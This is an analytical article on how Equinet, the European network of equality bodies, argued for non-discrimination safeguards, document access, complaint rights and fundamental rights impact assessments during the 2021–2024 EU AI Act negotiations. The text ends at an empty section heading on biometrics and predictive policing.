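# Equinet's advocacy on equality and non-discrimination in the EU AI Act negotiations, 2021–2024

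## Equality bodies, Equinet and the Commission's proposal of April 2021

Equinet, the European Network of Equality Bodies, brings together the public institutions that promote equality and assist victims of discrimination in European countries. From 2021 to 2024, while the European Union negotiated its Artificial Intelligence Act (AI Act), the network pressed EU lawmakers to give equality bodies usable access to the documentation that AI companies must keep and a part in enforcement and complaints, and to require written assessments of how an AI system affects people's rights. Many of these demands concerned only a few words in a few articles. Their importance depends on what equality bodies can do under national law and on what the European Commission's first draft already gave them.

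### What equality bodies do

Every EU member state must have at least one equality body. The Racial Equality Directive of 2000 introduced this obligation, and later directives on equal treatment of women and men repeated it for employment, self-employment and access to goods and services. The directives give equality bodies nearly the same tasks: providing victims with independent assistance with their complaints, conducting surveys, publishing reports and making recommendations. They do not define "assistance". According to the European Commission's *Equality bodies and the implementation of the Commission Recommendation on standards* (2021), member states have used this latitude to build institutions with very different mandates, powers and budgets. In about half of the member states, the equality body also has other functions, such as those of an ombudsperson or a national human rights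 institution.

Some equality bodies mainly support victims. They advise people on their rights, help them file complaints, try to broker settlements and, where national law allows it, go to court. The European Commission's *Analytical document* (2022) counts nine member states whose equality body can represent complainants in court, plus Austria and Malta, where one of two bodies can. In about half of the member states, an equality body may submit observations as *amicus curiae*, an expert who takes neither side. In about a third, it may sue without an identifiable victim. The EU Court of Justice accepted in *Feryn* (2008) that member states may allow such actions. The Commission considers them potentially very useful against discrimination by AI, which can disadvantage a large group without any member coming forward.

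Other equality bodies work more like tribunals. In the Commission's 2022 survey, bodies in seven member states reported that they could issue binding decisions on complaints, and in five of these they could also impose sanctions. The Council of Europe's *Tapping the full potential of Equality Bodies for a fairer Europe* reports that Romania's National Council for Combating Discrimination has fined high-level politicians several times for stigmatising statements about ethnic minorities. Sweden's Equality Ombudsman, by contrast, sued private firms that had discriminated against Muslim women. An equality body that rules on complaints has to look impartial, which makes it hard to also support victims, and in a few countries it gives them very little help for that reason.

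The power to demand information matters most in cases involving AI, and it varies widely between member states. In eight of the 27, no equality body reported a power to require files and documents. In four more, only some of the country's equality bodies had it. Equality bodies could fine those who refused, or seek a court order against them, in only four member states. These figures are rough, because the bodies supplied the answers themselves and the European Commission warns that the data are not always accurate or comparable. Even so, a right of access written into EU law would add little in some countries and a great deal in others.

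Some equality bodies also make little use of their formal powers. Among those that litigate, some pursued more than ten cases of ethnic or racial discrimination in 2019, and several pursued one or none. The European Commission attributes this largely to a lack of money, combined with the risk of having to pay the other side's costs. Two directives of May 2024 have since set minimum standards for equality bodies, which member states had to write into national law by 19 June 2026. Those standards were not yet in force during the AI Act negotiations.

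### Indirect discrimination and the burden of proof

Direct discrimination means treating someone worse because of a protected characteristic such as sex or ethnic origin. The Racial Equality Directive defines indirect discrimination as an apparently neutral provision, criterion or practice that puts people of a particular origin at a disadvantage compared with others. Other equality directives apply the same definition to the characteristics they cover. Such a rule is lawful if it serves a legitimate aim by appropriate and necessary means. For example, an employer may require every applicant to have an unbroken employment record. More women than men will fail this condition, so the employer must be able to justify it.

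Discrimination is hard to prove, because the evidence usually sits with the other side. EU equality law therefore divides the work. The complainant must establish facts from which a court may presume that discrimination took place. Once those facts are on the table the burden of proof shifts, and the respondent has to show that there was no breach. (The rule does not extend to criminal proceedings.)

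Both concepts presuppose that someone outside the organisation can find out which criterion it applied and whom that criterion disadvantaged. When software rather than a written rule sorts job applications, a rejected applicant may not know that software was involved. Even if the applicant does know, the "criterion" may be a weighting of dozens of features that nobody has written down, and the employer holds the results for other applicants, which would reveal a pattern. Allen and Masters (2020) explain in *Regulating for an Equal AI* that the opacity, complexity and unpredictability of many AI systems make it harder for victims and enforcement bodies to check whether a decision complied with equality law. Without facts that raise a presumption of discrimination, the burden of proof does not shift to the employer.

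An employer who bought the system may also know little more about its workings than the applicant does, because the developer holds the technical records. A record of how the system performed for women and men, or for different age groups, could supply the facts that a complainant needs, so whether an equality body can obtain one may affect whether a case succeeds. Shrishak and Pénicaud (2025), in *European Policy Guidelines on AI and Algorithm-Driven Discrimination*, a handbook for equality bodies, still count the lack of transparency and of meaningful information about public authorities' systems among the critical problems.

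### Equinet and its 2020 report

Equinet had 47 member organisations when it published its position paper on the Commission's draft, including some from outside the EU, such as the equality bodies of Norway, Serbia and Great Britain. A secretariat in Brussels runs the network, and the European Commission finances it. Equinet is an unusual participant in a legislative negotiation because its members are public authorities, many of which would have to apply the law, and its funder wrote the draft it was trying to change. Its publications carry a disclaimer that they do not necessarily reflect the position of individual members or of the Commission.

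Equinet's work on AI began in 2019, when its board noted that no European study had examined what automated decision-making meant for equality. That summer the network commissioned one from Robin Allen QC and Dee Masters, two British lawyers who run a consultancy on AI law. They surveyed Equinet's members, met them in Paris, Brussels and Berlin, and finished in the spring of 2020. Equinet had originally planned the study as an internal training tool. During the work it became clear that equality bodies could do little about AI without data protection authorities, other regulators and computer scientists, and the published report addresses these partners too.

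Allen and Masters make 30 recommendations. Seventeen are for equality bodies, which should, for instance, consider hiring data scientists, open inquiries into where AI is in use, look for gaps in national law and consider bringing test cases. Six are for national authorities, which should map how AI is used on their territory, publish the results and prepare a legal transparency requirement, perhaps through a public register of the state's own systems. The last seven concern Equinet, the EU and the Council of Europe, and include calls for lawmakers to consult equality bodies when drafting rules on AI and for these bodies to receive sufficiently broad powers.

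The report was well timed, as the Commission had opened a consultation in February 2020 on a White Paper about AI regulation. The White Paper dealt mainly with developers and sellers, while Equinet's report focused on the people affected by AI and how they could enforce their rights. Later Equinet papers return to that argument and to the call for regulators to work together. The 30 recommendations do not include a specific right for equality bodies to obtain documents from AI companies. That idea entered the debate in concrete form with the Commission's draft.

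### A product-safety law

The European Commission published its proposal on 21 April 2021. According to its first recital, reproduced in EU Monitor's *Considerations on COM(2021)206*, the purpose was to improve the functioning of the internal market through uniform rules on AI. The recital includes a high level of protection of health, safety and fundamental rights among the reasons of public interest. The European Parliament's summary also lists better enforcement of existing fundamental rights law as one of the proposal's objectives.

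The draft sorted AI by risk and banned a few practices outright. High-risk systems could enter the market if they met certain conditions. These systems included safety parts of regulated products and systems for the sensitive uses listed in Annex III, such as hiring, education, credit and policing. Limited-risk systems faced what the briefing *Artificial intelligence act* calls "very light transparency obligations", such as telling people that they are dealing with a machine. All other systems remained largely unrestricted.

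Most duties for high-risk systems fell on the provider, the company that develops a system or puts it on the market. Before sale, the provider had to draw up technical documentation, assess whether the system met the requirements, sign a declaration of conformity and affix the CE marking, which is also used on toys and electrical appliances. For most uses on the Annex III list, including hiring and credit, the provider made this assessment without an outside examiner. It also had to keep the documentation for ten years, enter the system in a public EU database and monitor its performance. The organisation that used the system on people, called the "user" in the draft and the "deployer" in the final law, had far fewer obligations.

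Enforcement followed the same model. Under Article 63, references to a "product" in the EU's 2019 market surveillance regulation were to include AI systems. National market surveillance authorities, which check goods on sale, could order a provider to correct, withdraw or recall a system. The proposal treated fundamental rights as another kind of risk for these authorities to handle, alongside health and safety. This approach suits discrimination poorly because a product defect is usually present wherever the product is used, while a hiring system may pass its tests and then disadvantage older applicants at one particular employer.

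### What Article 64 offered

Article 64 of the draft gave market surveillance authorities the most access to information. They would have full access to a provider's training, validation and testing data and, on a reasoned request, to the source code if they needed it to judge conformity. The draft provided the following for authorities that protect fundamental rights.

- Article 64(3): National public authorities or bodies that supervise or enforce EU obligations protecting fundamental rights, in relation to the use of Annex III systems, may request and access any documentation created or maintained under the regulation. They must need it to fulfil their mandate and stay within the limits of their jurisdiction. They must also inform the market surveillance authority of the request.
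- Article 64(4): Each member state identifies these authorities within three months of the law's entry into force, publishes the list and keeps it up to date.
- Article 64(5): If the documentation is insufficient to establish whether a breach of fundamental rights obligations has occurred, the authority may make a reasoned request for technical testing of the system. The market surveillance authority must organise the test within a reasonable time and closely involve the authority that asked for it.

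This was a considerable offer to an equality body that could not demand any documents under national law. Article 62 also required a market surveillance authority to inform the listed bodies when a provider reported a breach of fundamental rights obligations, and Article 65 required it to do so when it evaluated a system that endangered fundamental rights.

The wording left several questions open, however. Article 64 did not name equality bodies. A recital did, but recitals create no rights by themselves, and each government was to draw up the list itself. An institution that only advises victims might not count as one that "supervises or enforces" anything. The article did not specify who had to hand over the documents, how quickly or in what form, and it did not cover datasets or source code. The confidentiality rules in Article 70 restricted access further. Where police, immigration or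 asylum authorities had developed a high-risk system themselves, the technical documentation was to stay on their premises, and only security-cleared staff of the market surveillance authority could see it. Equality bodies would therefore have been unable to see the documentation in some of the cases where discrimination does the most harm.

The draft gave people affected by an AI system no way to complain, as Equinet's *Regulating for European AI that Protects and Advances Equality* later objected. The only appeal procedure in the enforcement chapters concerned decisions of notified bodies, the private or public examiners that certify some systems, and it was open to parties with a legitimate interest in the certificate. A rejected job applicant would be unlikely to qualify. The draft also did not require users to assess, before deploying a high-risk system, how it might affect the rights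 of the people concerned. It referred only to the data protection impact assessment that users might already have to carry out under the General Data Protection Regulation. This gap also weakened equality bodies' power of access, since Article 64(3) covered only documents that the draft itself required. An equality body could request the provider's general documentation of a system, but no one had to document its effects in a particular workplace or benefits office.

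### From proposal to law

Under the EU's ordinary legislative procedure, the Commission proposes a law, and the European Parliament and the Council, which represents the member states' governments, must agree on a common text. The Council settled its position on the AI Act in December 2022 and the Parliament in June 2023. Negotiators for the two institutions and the Commission then met in trilogues, closed meetings to work out a compromise, and reached political agreement in December 2023. According to Equinet's *Artificial Intelligence and Equality*, the network contributed from the White Paper consultation of 2020 up to the last round of these talks. Parliament and Council adopted the law in the spring of 2024. It is numbered (EU) 2024/1689 and dated 13 June 2024, and it keeps the access power of draft Article 64(3), reworded, as Article 77(1).

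## Equinet's first demands, 2021–2022

The Commission took comments on its proposal until 6 August 2021 and received 304, according to the legal news site JD Supra. One was an undated comment from Equinet. The network supported the initiative as a chance for the EU to lead the world in AI regulation that protects fundamental rights. But it said the proposal contained "insufficient guarantees" that anyone could effectively identify, prevent or remedy discrimination by AI, especially in the parts on monitoring, compliance and enforcement.

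A set of key recommendations accompanied the comment. Equinet made its case at greater length in the position paper *Regulating for European AI that Protects and Advances Equality*, which Milla Vidina wrote with contributions from a working group of Equinet's members. The paper's date is unclear. It has a 2021 copyright line, and one passage still calls the Commission's proposal "forthcoming" while others cite its articles, so Vidina probably began before April 2021 and revised the text later. According to LégiSocial's *Intelligence artificielle et principe de non-discrimination* (2022), France's equality body, the Defender of Rights, announced a French version on 21 June 2022 as a joint opinion with Equinet. Equinet later dated the paper July 2022. By then the Commission's proposal was more than a year old, but neither the Council nor the Parliament had settled its position.

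The paper contains eight recommendations to EU lawmakers:

1. Make equality a central consideration in any EU regulation on AI.
2. Give people affected by AI effective ways to complain and obtain redress.
3. Define "harm" and "risk" by fundamental rights and not by product safety.
4. Require equality impact assessments before and after deployment, over a system's whole life.
5. Place enforceable "equality duties" on all developers and users.
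6. Let the rules vary by risk only after a mandatory assessment of effects on equality and human rights.
7. Oblige the new national regulators to consult equality bodies.
8. Require cooperation between the enforcement bodies, nationally and at European level, and fund it.

### Groups that no protected ground covers

Equinet begins by claiming that AI systems inherently work through exclusion and differentiation. The claim applies better to programs that rank job applicants than to programs that translate documents. Equinet's legal argument starts from the EU equality directives, which prohibit discrimination on a closed list of grounds: sex, racial or ethnic origin, religion or belief, disability, age and sexual orientation. An algorithm can form its own groups from patterns in data, and these need not match any ground on the list.

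In the press release that LégiSocial reproduces, the French Defender of Rights gave the example of data-mining tools against benefit fraud, which had concentrated checks on certain people because of where they lived and their family situation. EU equality directives protect neither characteristic as such. Residents of a targeted district can argue indirect discrimination if most of them belong to an ethnic minority, but the directives may not protect people whom the algorithm singles out for renting privately and moving twice in three years.

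Equinet wanted the Act to name non-discrimination as a leading objective, so that it could provide ways to identify and redress the full range of discriminatory practices. This would not fully address the problem Equinet had described, because a stated objective may influence how courts read a law but does not add a protected ground to the EU's equality directives. Most distinctions between people are lawful. A bank, for example, may turn down borrowers who have missed payments. Lawmakers would therefore have to decide which of the groups an algorithm creates deserve protection, and Equinet proposed no test for that.

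### Complaints that start an investigation

The draft had no complaint procedure, which Equinet considered especially serious because victims of discrimination by AI already struggle to access justice. It asked for individual and collective redress for harm from any AI system, whatever its risk class. It also wanted people to have a right not to be subject to systems that violate the Act, and a right to an intelligible explanation of decisions involving AI. Under its proposals, equality bodies and public-interest organisations could complain to the national supervisory authority about a system that threatens equality, and the authority would have to investigate.

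The automatic investigation would have helped equality bodies considerably, because a body that can oblige the regulator to investigate benefits from the regulator's access to training data and source code without having that access itself. Draft Article 64(5) provided for a technical test only as a last resort.

Equinet argued that equality bodies suit this role because they already advise victims, handle complaints and litigate. It did not specify how thorough an investigation had to be, how soon it had to end or whether the regulator could reject an unfounded complaint. Without such rules, an understaffed regulator could open a case and take no further action.

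### Harm beyond product safety

Article 7 of the draft set out when the Commission could add systems to the high-risk list. Equinet found the article's definition of harm unclear and inconsistent with EU equality law. It argued that protecting consumers from dangerous products differs from protecting people's rights, so the Act should have separate safeguards for each, with stricter ones for rights. Equinet also wanted affected groups to have a guaranteed role in assessing the risk, and the concept of harm to cover immaterial, societal or collective damage. A rejected applicant, for instance, suffers no injury and may never learn why the application failed. The damage may become visible only in aggregate, when the same software rejects older people across a whole industry.

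Equinet overstated its case when it wrote that the high-risk classification rested "exclusively" on product safety legislation. That was true of safety components of regulated products, but the Annex III list covered uses such as hiring and policing, which product law does not regulate. The European Commission had also presented the proposal as addressing high risks to safety and to fundamental rights "equally". The criticism fits the duties that followed from classification much better. Technical documentation, self-assessment and the CE marking all come from product law, and a provider could complete them without speaking to anyone the system affects.

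### Assessing before sorting

Equinet's most ambitious demand was that mandatory assessments determine each system's risk level. The Commission's draft instead used a list fixed in advance to decide which systems faced strict rules. Under Equinet's proposal, the law could vary the degree of oversight, the sanctions and the compensation only after an assessment. Assessments would continue after deployment, and Equinet's French version, *Pour une IA européenne protectrice et garante du principe de non-discrimination* (2022), adds that they should take place at regular intervals. Third parties would take part, so that developers and users did not judge their own systems alone.

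The paper is inconsistent about which systems need these assessments. One recommendation limits them to systems whose uses show "evident discrimination risks", while another makes them the basis for determining risk levels in general. The first recommendation would require someone to identify the risky systems before any assessment takes place.

Equinet also supports the demand by claiming that Article 35(3)(a) of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) requires a data protection impact assessment for all machine learning systems, so that an AI Act without mandatory assessments could lead to fragmented protection. The claim about the GDPR is wrong as stated, because the article does not mention machine learning. It requires an assessment when an organisation uses automated processing to evaluate people's personal aspects systematically and extensively, and uses the results to make decisions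 that have legal or similarly significant effects on them. Software that decides which job applicants to reject will usually meet this description, but a model that predicts when a pump will fail does not, and if the model uses no personal data, the GDPR does not apply to it.

The narrower claim would still have helped Equinet, since many of the systems that worry equality bodies do need an assessment under the GDPR. But the GDPR is a poor precedent for assessing every system first, because Article 35(1) requires a full assessment only where processing is likely to result in a high risk, and organisations must roughly judge that risk beforehand.

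Assessing every system, spam filters as well as hiring tools, would have been expensive, especially for small firms, and developers would not have known which rules applied to them until the assessment was over. Equinet did not estimate the cost. Regulators would also have had to check the results, and the Commission expected the national supervisory authorities to need only one to 25 full-time posts per member state. *An EU Artificial Intelligence Act for Fundamental Rights*, a joint civil society statement by European Digital Rights (EDRi), Access Now, Panoptykon Foundation and colleagues (2021), called this staffing clearly insufficient even for the draft as it stood. The think tank CIPL (2021) welcomed the Commission's approach because it regulated high-risk uses rather than the technology itself.

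The argument for assessing first is that a fixed list can leave out systems that discriminate. Insurance was not among the eight areas in Annex III, and the Commission could add new systems only within those areas. An insurer could have used a pricing system that charged some ethnic groups more, and the Act would not have required anyone to check for it. Whether a system is on the list also matters because most non-discrimination rules in the Act as adopted target only high-risk systems, as *It's complicated* (2025) found.

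A short screening of all systems that inform decisions about people, with a full assessment only of those that raise concerns, would probably have brought much of the benefit at a far lower cost. Equinet's phrase about evident risks suggests a similar approach, although discrimination by software is often not evident until someone tests for it. Companies that screen their own systems also have an incentive to find no problems, which supports Equinet's demand for outside participants.

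### Equality duties

Ordinary discrimination law tells an organisation what it must not do. An equality duty, as Equinet defines it, is a positive legal obligation to promote equality and prevent discrimination. Its earlier studies had identified three types in European countries:

- **Preventive duties** require public and private organisations to take measures against discrimination and harassment in employment or in the provision of goods and services. A company that sells hiring software might have to test it for bias before each release.
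- **Institutional duties** require public and private organisations to promote equality for their employees or for the people who use their services. An AI developer might have to recruit a more diverse workforce.
- **Mainstreaming duties** require public authorities to have due regard to equality when they legislate, budget, regulate or make policy. A benefits agency would have to consider the effects on different groups before it decided to automate its checks.

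Equinet wanted all three for AI, with mainstreaming duties for public authorities as a minimum, and effective, proportionate and dissuasive sanctions for breaches. The duties would give the impact assessments some force. If an assessment shows that a system disadvantages women, the developer can ignore the finding unless the law requires action on it.

Equinet cites Articles 8 and 10 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the EU as a legal basis. These articles commit the Union to pursuing equality in its own activities. They give EU lawmakers a good reason to consider equality duties for software companies, but they do not impose any, so the AI Act would have had to create them.

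### A duty to consult equality bodies

Equinet doubted that market surveillance authorities could protect fundamental rights, alone or with other regulators that did not specialise in them. It wanted these authorities to consult equality bodies whenever enforcement concerned equality or non-discrimination. It also asked for a clear division of labour between market surveillance, data protection and equality authorities, because it expected confusion and duplicated work otherwise. It proposed a permanent national framework for cooperation between them, with secure funding. Equinet thought equality bodies would also need working relationships with computer scientists, engineers, digital rights groups and the organisations that write technical standards.

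To support its argument, Equinet wrote that the draft mentioned cooperation between authorities in only two places, the right to request documents and the right to request a test. This overlooks the duties to inform fundamental rights bodies in Articles 62 and 65. The omission only slightly weakens the argument, because receiving information is much less than being able to influence a decision.

Equinet's proposal did not set a deadline for the consultation or require the regulator to give reasons when it disregarded the advice. Equality bodies that rule on complaints might also have to advise on a system and later judge a case about it, which could put their impartiality in doubt. Bodies with no staff to respond would benefit little from a right to be consulted.

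The paper did not include a demand for better access to documents, although Article 64(3) was the most concrete power the draft offered equality bodies. Equinet later made that demand in *Ensuring European AI that Protects and Promotes Equality for All* (2023).

### The civil society statement of November 2021

Ten organisations, including EDRi and Access Now, drafted the joint statement published on 30 November 2021, between Equinet's comment and its position paper. Like Equinet, they objected to fixed risk categories. They called the Commission's approach "dysfunctional" because the level of risk also depends on where and how someone uses a system. Their demands were more modest than Equinet's. They wanted lawmakers to make the lists easier to update and to require impact assessments only from users of high-risk systems, while encouraging preliminary assessments for other systems.

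| Subject | Equinet's position paper | Civil society statement |
|---|---|---|
| Individual rights | Explanation of decisions; no exposure to systems that break the Act | The same |
| Complaints that trigger an investigation | From equality bodies and public-interest organisations | From public-interest organisations |
| Impact assessments | Before and after deployment, as the basis for risk levels | Before deployment, for high-risk systems |
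| Equality bodies | Mandatory consultation during enforcement | A part in setting technical standards |
| Equality duties | For all developers and users | None |
| Further bans | None | Emotion recognition, crime prediction about individuals or groups, and others |
| Public register | No demand | Users register each deployment of a high-risk system |

The two texts describe the individual rights in such similar words that one may have drawn on the other, or both on a common source. Because the date of Equinet's paper is uncertain, it is impossible to tell which came first. The statement is more precise about what an assessment would have to include. It would have to name the groups likely to be affected and cover accessibility, the environment and the wider public interest. Equinet went further on enforcement, and several of its demands there would also have given its own members new powers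 or resources.

The statement refers to 114 organisations, but its list of signatories has 120 names, and EDRi's *Civil society calls on the EU to put fundamental rights first* (2021) counts EDRi and 119 others. Equinet did not sign, most likely because its members are public authorities and not campaign groups. The similarly named Equinox Initiative for Racial Justice did sign.

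## Amendments and joint statement during the 2023 trilogues

According to *Artificial intelligence act*, Parliament adopted its position in June 2023 by 499 votes to 28, with 93 abstentions, and the trilogues could then begin. Statewatch complained in the news item *EU* that the secrecy of these talks made it even harder for organisations to influence them.

In July Equinet published recommendations for the negotiators. An appendix showed the Council's text, Parliament's text and Equinet's proposed wording in three columns. Equinet had questioned the design of the whole law in its 2022 position paper, but most of these proposals changed only a few words in existing articles. That made them easier to adopt, since the negotiators were working from two finished texts.

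Equinet relied mainly on Parliament's version and asked negotiators to take over five of its provisions unchanged. One was Article 29a, which required deployers to carry out a fundamental rights impact assessment (FRIA), a written assessment, before use, of how a high-risk system may affect people's rights. The others were Articles 52 and 68c on information for people affected by AI, Article 65(2) on systems that present a risk, and Article 68b on challenging a regulator's decision in court. Equinet redrafted six more provisions. ("Supervisory authority" was Parliament's name for the market surveillance authority.)

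| Provision | Council, December 2022 | Parliament, June 2023 | Equinet, July 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Article 64(3), access to documents | When necessary for a body's competences, within its jurisdiction; mentions non-discrimination | Same limits; no mention of non-discrimination | In accessible form, when necessary for the mandate; no jurisdiction limit; keeps the Council's mention |
| Article 64(5), testing | If documents are insufficient | The same | Also if documents are unclear or inaccessible |
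| Article 68a, complaints | Any natural or legal person (in another article) | Affected individuals and groups | Also equality bodies and organisations with a legitimate interest |
| Article 59(4), staff of the regulator | Well qualified | Expertise in AI, fundamental rights and other fields | Also training with help from equality bodies |
| Article 63(7), other authorities | Member states facilitate coordination | Supervisory authorities coordinate | Supervisory authorities cooperate, including on non-discrimination |
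| Recital 79 | Protects equality bodies' powers and independence | Mentions only their access to documents | The Council's protection, plus a reference to the planned directives on equality bodies |

### Making the documents usable

Equinet's most detailed proposed changes concerned the power in Article 64(3) to access documentation. It wanted equality bodies to receive this documentation "in accessible language and format", because too much information can hinder them as much as too little. For example, an equality body that asks about a hiring system might receive hundreds of pages of test metrics that nobody on its staff can understand.

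The amendment did not specify who had to make the documents readable. Providers write technical documentation for engineers and regulators, so a plain version may not exist. "Accessible language" could mean plain language or the language of the country, and under the latter meaning a provider could have complied with a translation that was just as hard to follow.

Equinet also proposed changing the conditions for access. Parliament's text allowed access when necessary for "the fulfilment of the competences" under a body's mandate and "within the limits of their jurisdiction". Equinet's amendment deleted the reference to jurisdiction and required only that access be necessary for "effectively fulfilling their mandate". Equinet reasoned that some member states had never given their equality bodies the power to demand information, so a company there could argue that the body had no competence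 to see the file. It also pointed out that the recital required only that access be necessary under the body's mandate, and it wanted the article to match.

Equinet's proposed change to Article 64(3) would have helped most in the eight member states where no equality body had reported a power to require documents. But Equinet left Article 64(4) as Parliament had written it, although it had announced a change there too in its summary. An equality body would therefore have gained nothing from the new Article 64(3) if its government left it off the list of entitled authorities.

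The draft of Article 64(5) already allowed a technical test when the documentation was insufficient. Equinet's amendment added that documentation could be insufficient because it was not clear and accessible enough. An equality body could then have asked the supervisory authority to test a hiring system, for example on matched applications from women and men, without first having to understand all the documentation. The supervisory authority would have done the testing, still with no deadline beyond "reasonable time".

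### Complaints, corrective action and cooperation

Article 65(2) of Parliament's text, which Equinet did not draft, would have given equality bodies their strongest power. As Equinet read it, a supervisory authority that identified a risk to fundamental rights would have had to inform equality bodies immediately and cooperate fully with them, and equality bodies could themselves have required a company to correct, withdraw or recall a system. This would have been a new role for institutions that mainly advise victims, and it would have required technical staff.

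Equinet proposed extending the right to complain in Parliament's Article 68a to equality bodies and other organisations with a legitimate interest in compliance. It argued that victims often do not know that an AI system has discriminated against them, so these organisations must be able to complain in their own name and without an identifiable victim. The proposed article did not explicitly allow complaints without an identifiable victim, but it did not require a victim either. In 2022, Equinet had asked that such complaints oblige the regulator to investigate, but the new proposal only required the supervisory authority to report on progress and outcome.

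The Council of the EU had already gone some way towards this. According to *Council of EU* (2022), a press release on its position, any natural or legal person could complain to the market surveillance authority, which would handle the complaint under its own procedures. Equinet welcomed this mechanism, but Equinet's three-column table does not include it. The table pairs Parliament's Article 68a with the Council's Article 68a, which deals with testing facilities.

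Equinet feared that supervisory authorities and equality bodies would reach contradictory findings. A supervisory authority might find that a hiring system complies with the AI Act while an equality body finds that an employer discriminates by using it. Both could be right, since they apply different laws, but the employer would struggle to know what to do. As evidence of the problem, Equinet wrote that over 30 equality bodies in the EU already decide cases and issue sanctions. That figure is hard to reconcile with the Commission's 2022 survey, in which bodies in only seven member states said they could issue binding decisions.

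Equinet's summary described an obligation to consult equality bodies on discrimination complaints, but its draft article was weaker: supervisory authorities would "inform and cooperate, as appropriate". Equinet also proposed modest changes to Articles 59(4) and 63(7). Equality bodies would help train regulators' staff, which Equinet described as an inexpensive way to transfer knowledge. Regulators would also cooperate with other authorities on discrimination as well as on product law.

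Equinet combined the two institutions' texts in Recital 79. It kept the Council's assurance that the Act would not affect the powers and independence of equality bodies, and added a reference to the two then-proposed directives on standards for equality bodies and their provisions on resources. Many equality bodies cannot afford the specialists needed for AI cases, and a recital cannot oblige a government to pay for them.

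### The joint statement of November 2023

By autumn Equinet had concluded that the talks had "partially fallen short" on equality and fundamental rights. It said so when announcing a joint statement with the European Network of National Human Rights Institutions (ENNHRI). ENNHRI's members, like Equinet's, are independent public authorities, but their mandate covers human rights in general. Together the two networks represented over 60 authorities in more than 40 European states.

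The statement is undated. Indecosa's *Defenseur des droits et Intelligence Artificielle* (2023), which reposts a text by France's Defender of Rights and its national human rights institution, gives the date as 20 November 2023. That date fits the other evidence. The statement cites an opinion of 23 October and addresses negotiators at a "decisive point", and EDRi's *Civil society statement* (2023) says the next trilogue was due on 6 December.

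Equinet and ENNHRI made seven demands:

1. Return to the Commission's rule that every system on the list of sensitive uses is high-risk.
2. Oblige national regulators and the planned European AI Office to cooperate with equality bodies and human rights institutions, and fund these bodies for the work.
3. Let individuals, equality bodies and other organisations complain to both the national regulators and the AI Office.
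4. Require independent checks of all foundation models, the large general-purpose models on which developers build other systems.
5. Keep Parliament's version of the FRIA, for private as well as public deployers.
6. Ban biometric and surveillance practices that risk discrimination.
7. Ban predictive policing in a separate provision.

The networks objected to a compromise that limited collective redress to consumer protection law. The objection is sound, because people denied a job or benefit by an algorithm have not bought anything and may not count as consumers.

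### The high-risk filter

The Council added a condition that would exclude Annex III systems from the high-risk category if they were unlikely to cause serious violations of fundamental rights or other significant risks. Parliament also made listed systems high-risk only if they posed a significant risk of harm.

The governments had a reasonable case, because a list of broad areas can cover trivial software. Under such a list, the developer of a program that sorts job applications by arrival time would have to produce the same documentation as the developer of one that ranks the applicants. The law firm Wilson Sonsini's note *Council of the EU Proposes Amendments to Draft AI Act* (2022) described the Council's position as more business-friendly overall. The employers' federation BusinessEurope (2022) commended the Council's decisions on classification, but still feared that the Act would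 significantly limit the use of AI in Europe and warned that Europe must not lose the "AI race".

Equinet and ENNHRI objected above all to letting providers apply the filter to their own systems. Providers would usually have no expertise in equality law, and they would have a reason to play down the risks because a low rating would spare them regulatory scrutiny. The networks also expected legal uncertainty and, citing an opinion of Parliament's Legal Service, argued that the filter conflicted with the Act's stated aim of a better internal market. If each provider decides for itself, two similar products can end up under different rules.

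The filter also mattered to equality bodies for a reason not given in the statement. Both the access power and the FRIA applied only to high-risk systems, so a provider that wrongly declared its hiring tool harmless could leave an equality body without a file to request or an assessment to read. A narrow filter, with a regulator checking each exemption, would have partly met this objection while still exempting the program that sorts by date. The networks instead asked for the Commission's original rule.

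Equinet's July recommendations had not covered Article 6. The civil society organisations had criticised the filter that month, with much the same argument about providers who under-classify their own systems.

### Why deployers should assess, in companies too

The European Parliament's proposed Article 29a required deployers of nearly all systems listed in Annex III to carry out a fundamental rights impact assessment (FRIA) before first use. The assessment had to identify the groups likely to be affected, the foreseeable effects on their rights, the specific risks to vulnerable groups and a detailed plan to reduce the harm. Deployers that could not produce such a plan could not use the system. Deployers also had to notify the supervisory authority and, as far as possible, involve representatives of the people affected, including equality bodies, and give them six weeks to respond. Small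 and medium-sized enterprises could skip this consultation but not the assessment.

The argument for making deployers do this is that a system can pass its provider's tests and still discriminate in use, for instance if an employer sets a high cut-off score. The networks cited the view of the European Data Protection Supervisor, the EU institutions' data protection authority, that a provider's assessment may not match the risks at the moment of deployment. They also compared AI with products that injured people even though their makers had identified the dangers during development. That comparison shows the limits of the provider's assessment, but not that a second assessment by the user would have prevented the injuries.

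A companion paper, Equinet's *Ensuring strong equality and fundamental rights safeguards in the political agreement*, adds a legal reason for the fundamental rights impact assessment (FRIA). Discrimination law applies to those who use AI systems on people, and equality bodies need evidence of the systems' effects to enforce it. A FRIA would have produced some of this evidence before anyone complained, and equality bodies could have obtained it through their power to access documents required by the Act. For equality bodies, this is the best argument for the FRIA, because the Commission's draft required no such record.

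One compromise under discussion limited the duty to the public sector. Private companies would instead have fallen under the proposed Corporate Sustainability Due Diligence Directive, a law requiring large companies to look for human rights and environmental harm in their business. This would have spared companies overlapping work and fitted the Council's general aim of making the rules less burdensome. Parliament had also made some allowance for the burden by letting deployers reuse earlier assessments in similar cases and combine the FRIA with a data protection impact assessment.

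Equinet and ENNHRI replied that companies are as much a source of AI discrimination as public authorities, and that the directive required less information than Parliament's FRIA. A public employment service and a private recruitment agency could have used the same software on the same jobseekers, but only the public service would have had to examine its effects in the detail Parliament wanted. Because the directive covered only large companies, a smaller agency would have been exempt from both the directive and the FRIA.

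The networks also opposed cuts to the FRIA's content. They argued that deployers need clear and prescriptive instructions on what to record because AI systems are opaque, and that feedback from equality bodies would make the results more accurate. They did not discuss how equality bodies would handle the workload if every large bank, employer and government agency sent them an assessment with a six-week deadline. They also wanted deployers to repeat the FRIA periodically, although the Parliament text they were defending required a new one only when the deployer considered the earlier one no longer valid.

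### Foundation models

Parliament had required the providers of all foundation models, including free and open-source ones, to identify and reduce foreseeable risks to fundamental rights, examine their data for bias and register their models. The trilogue negotiators were considering tiered duties instead, with independent vetting only for "high-impact" models. Equinet and ENNHRI welcomed the vetting but wanted it to cover every foundation model and general-purpose system, and to be done by testers with expertise in equality, with input from affected people.

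They based this on the "proven systemic harm" of such models, for which the statement cites no evidence. Vetting every model, however small, would also have been costly. Their demands on the AI Office were easier to justify. The office was to enforce the rules on the most powerful models, and without an equivalent of Articles 64 and 65, equality bodies would have had no right to see its technical documentation or hear from it about risks.

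In the text that Indecosa reposted on 5 December, the two French authorities warned that the latest plan relied only on codes of conduct and self-regulation, with no immediate penalty for violations.

### Biometrics and predictive policing

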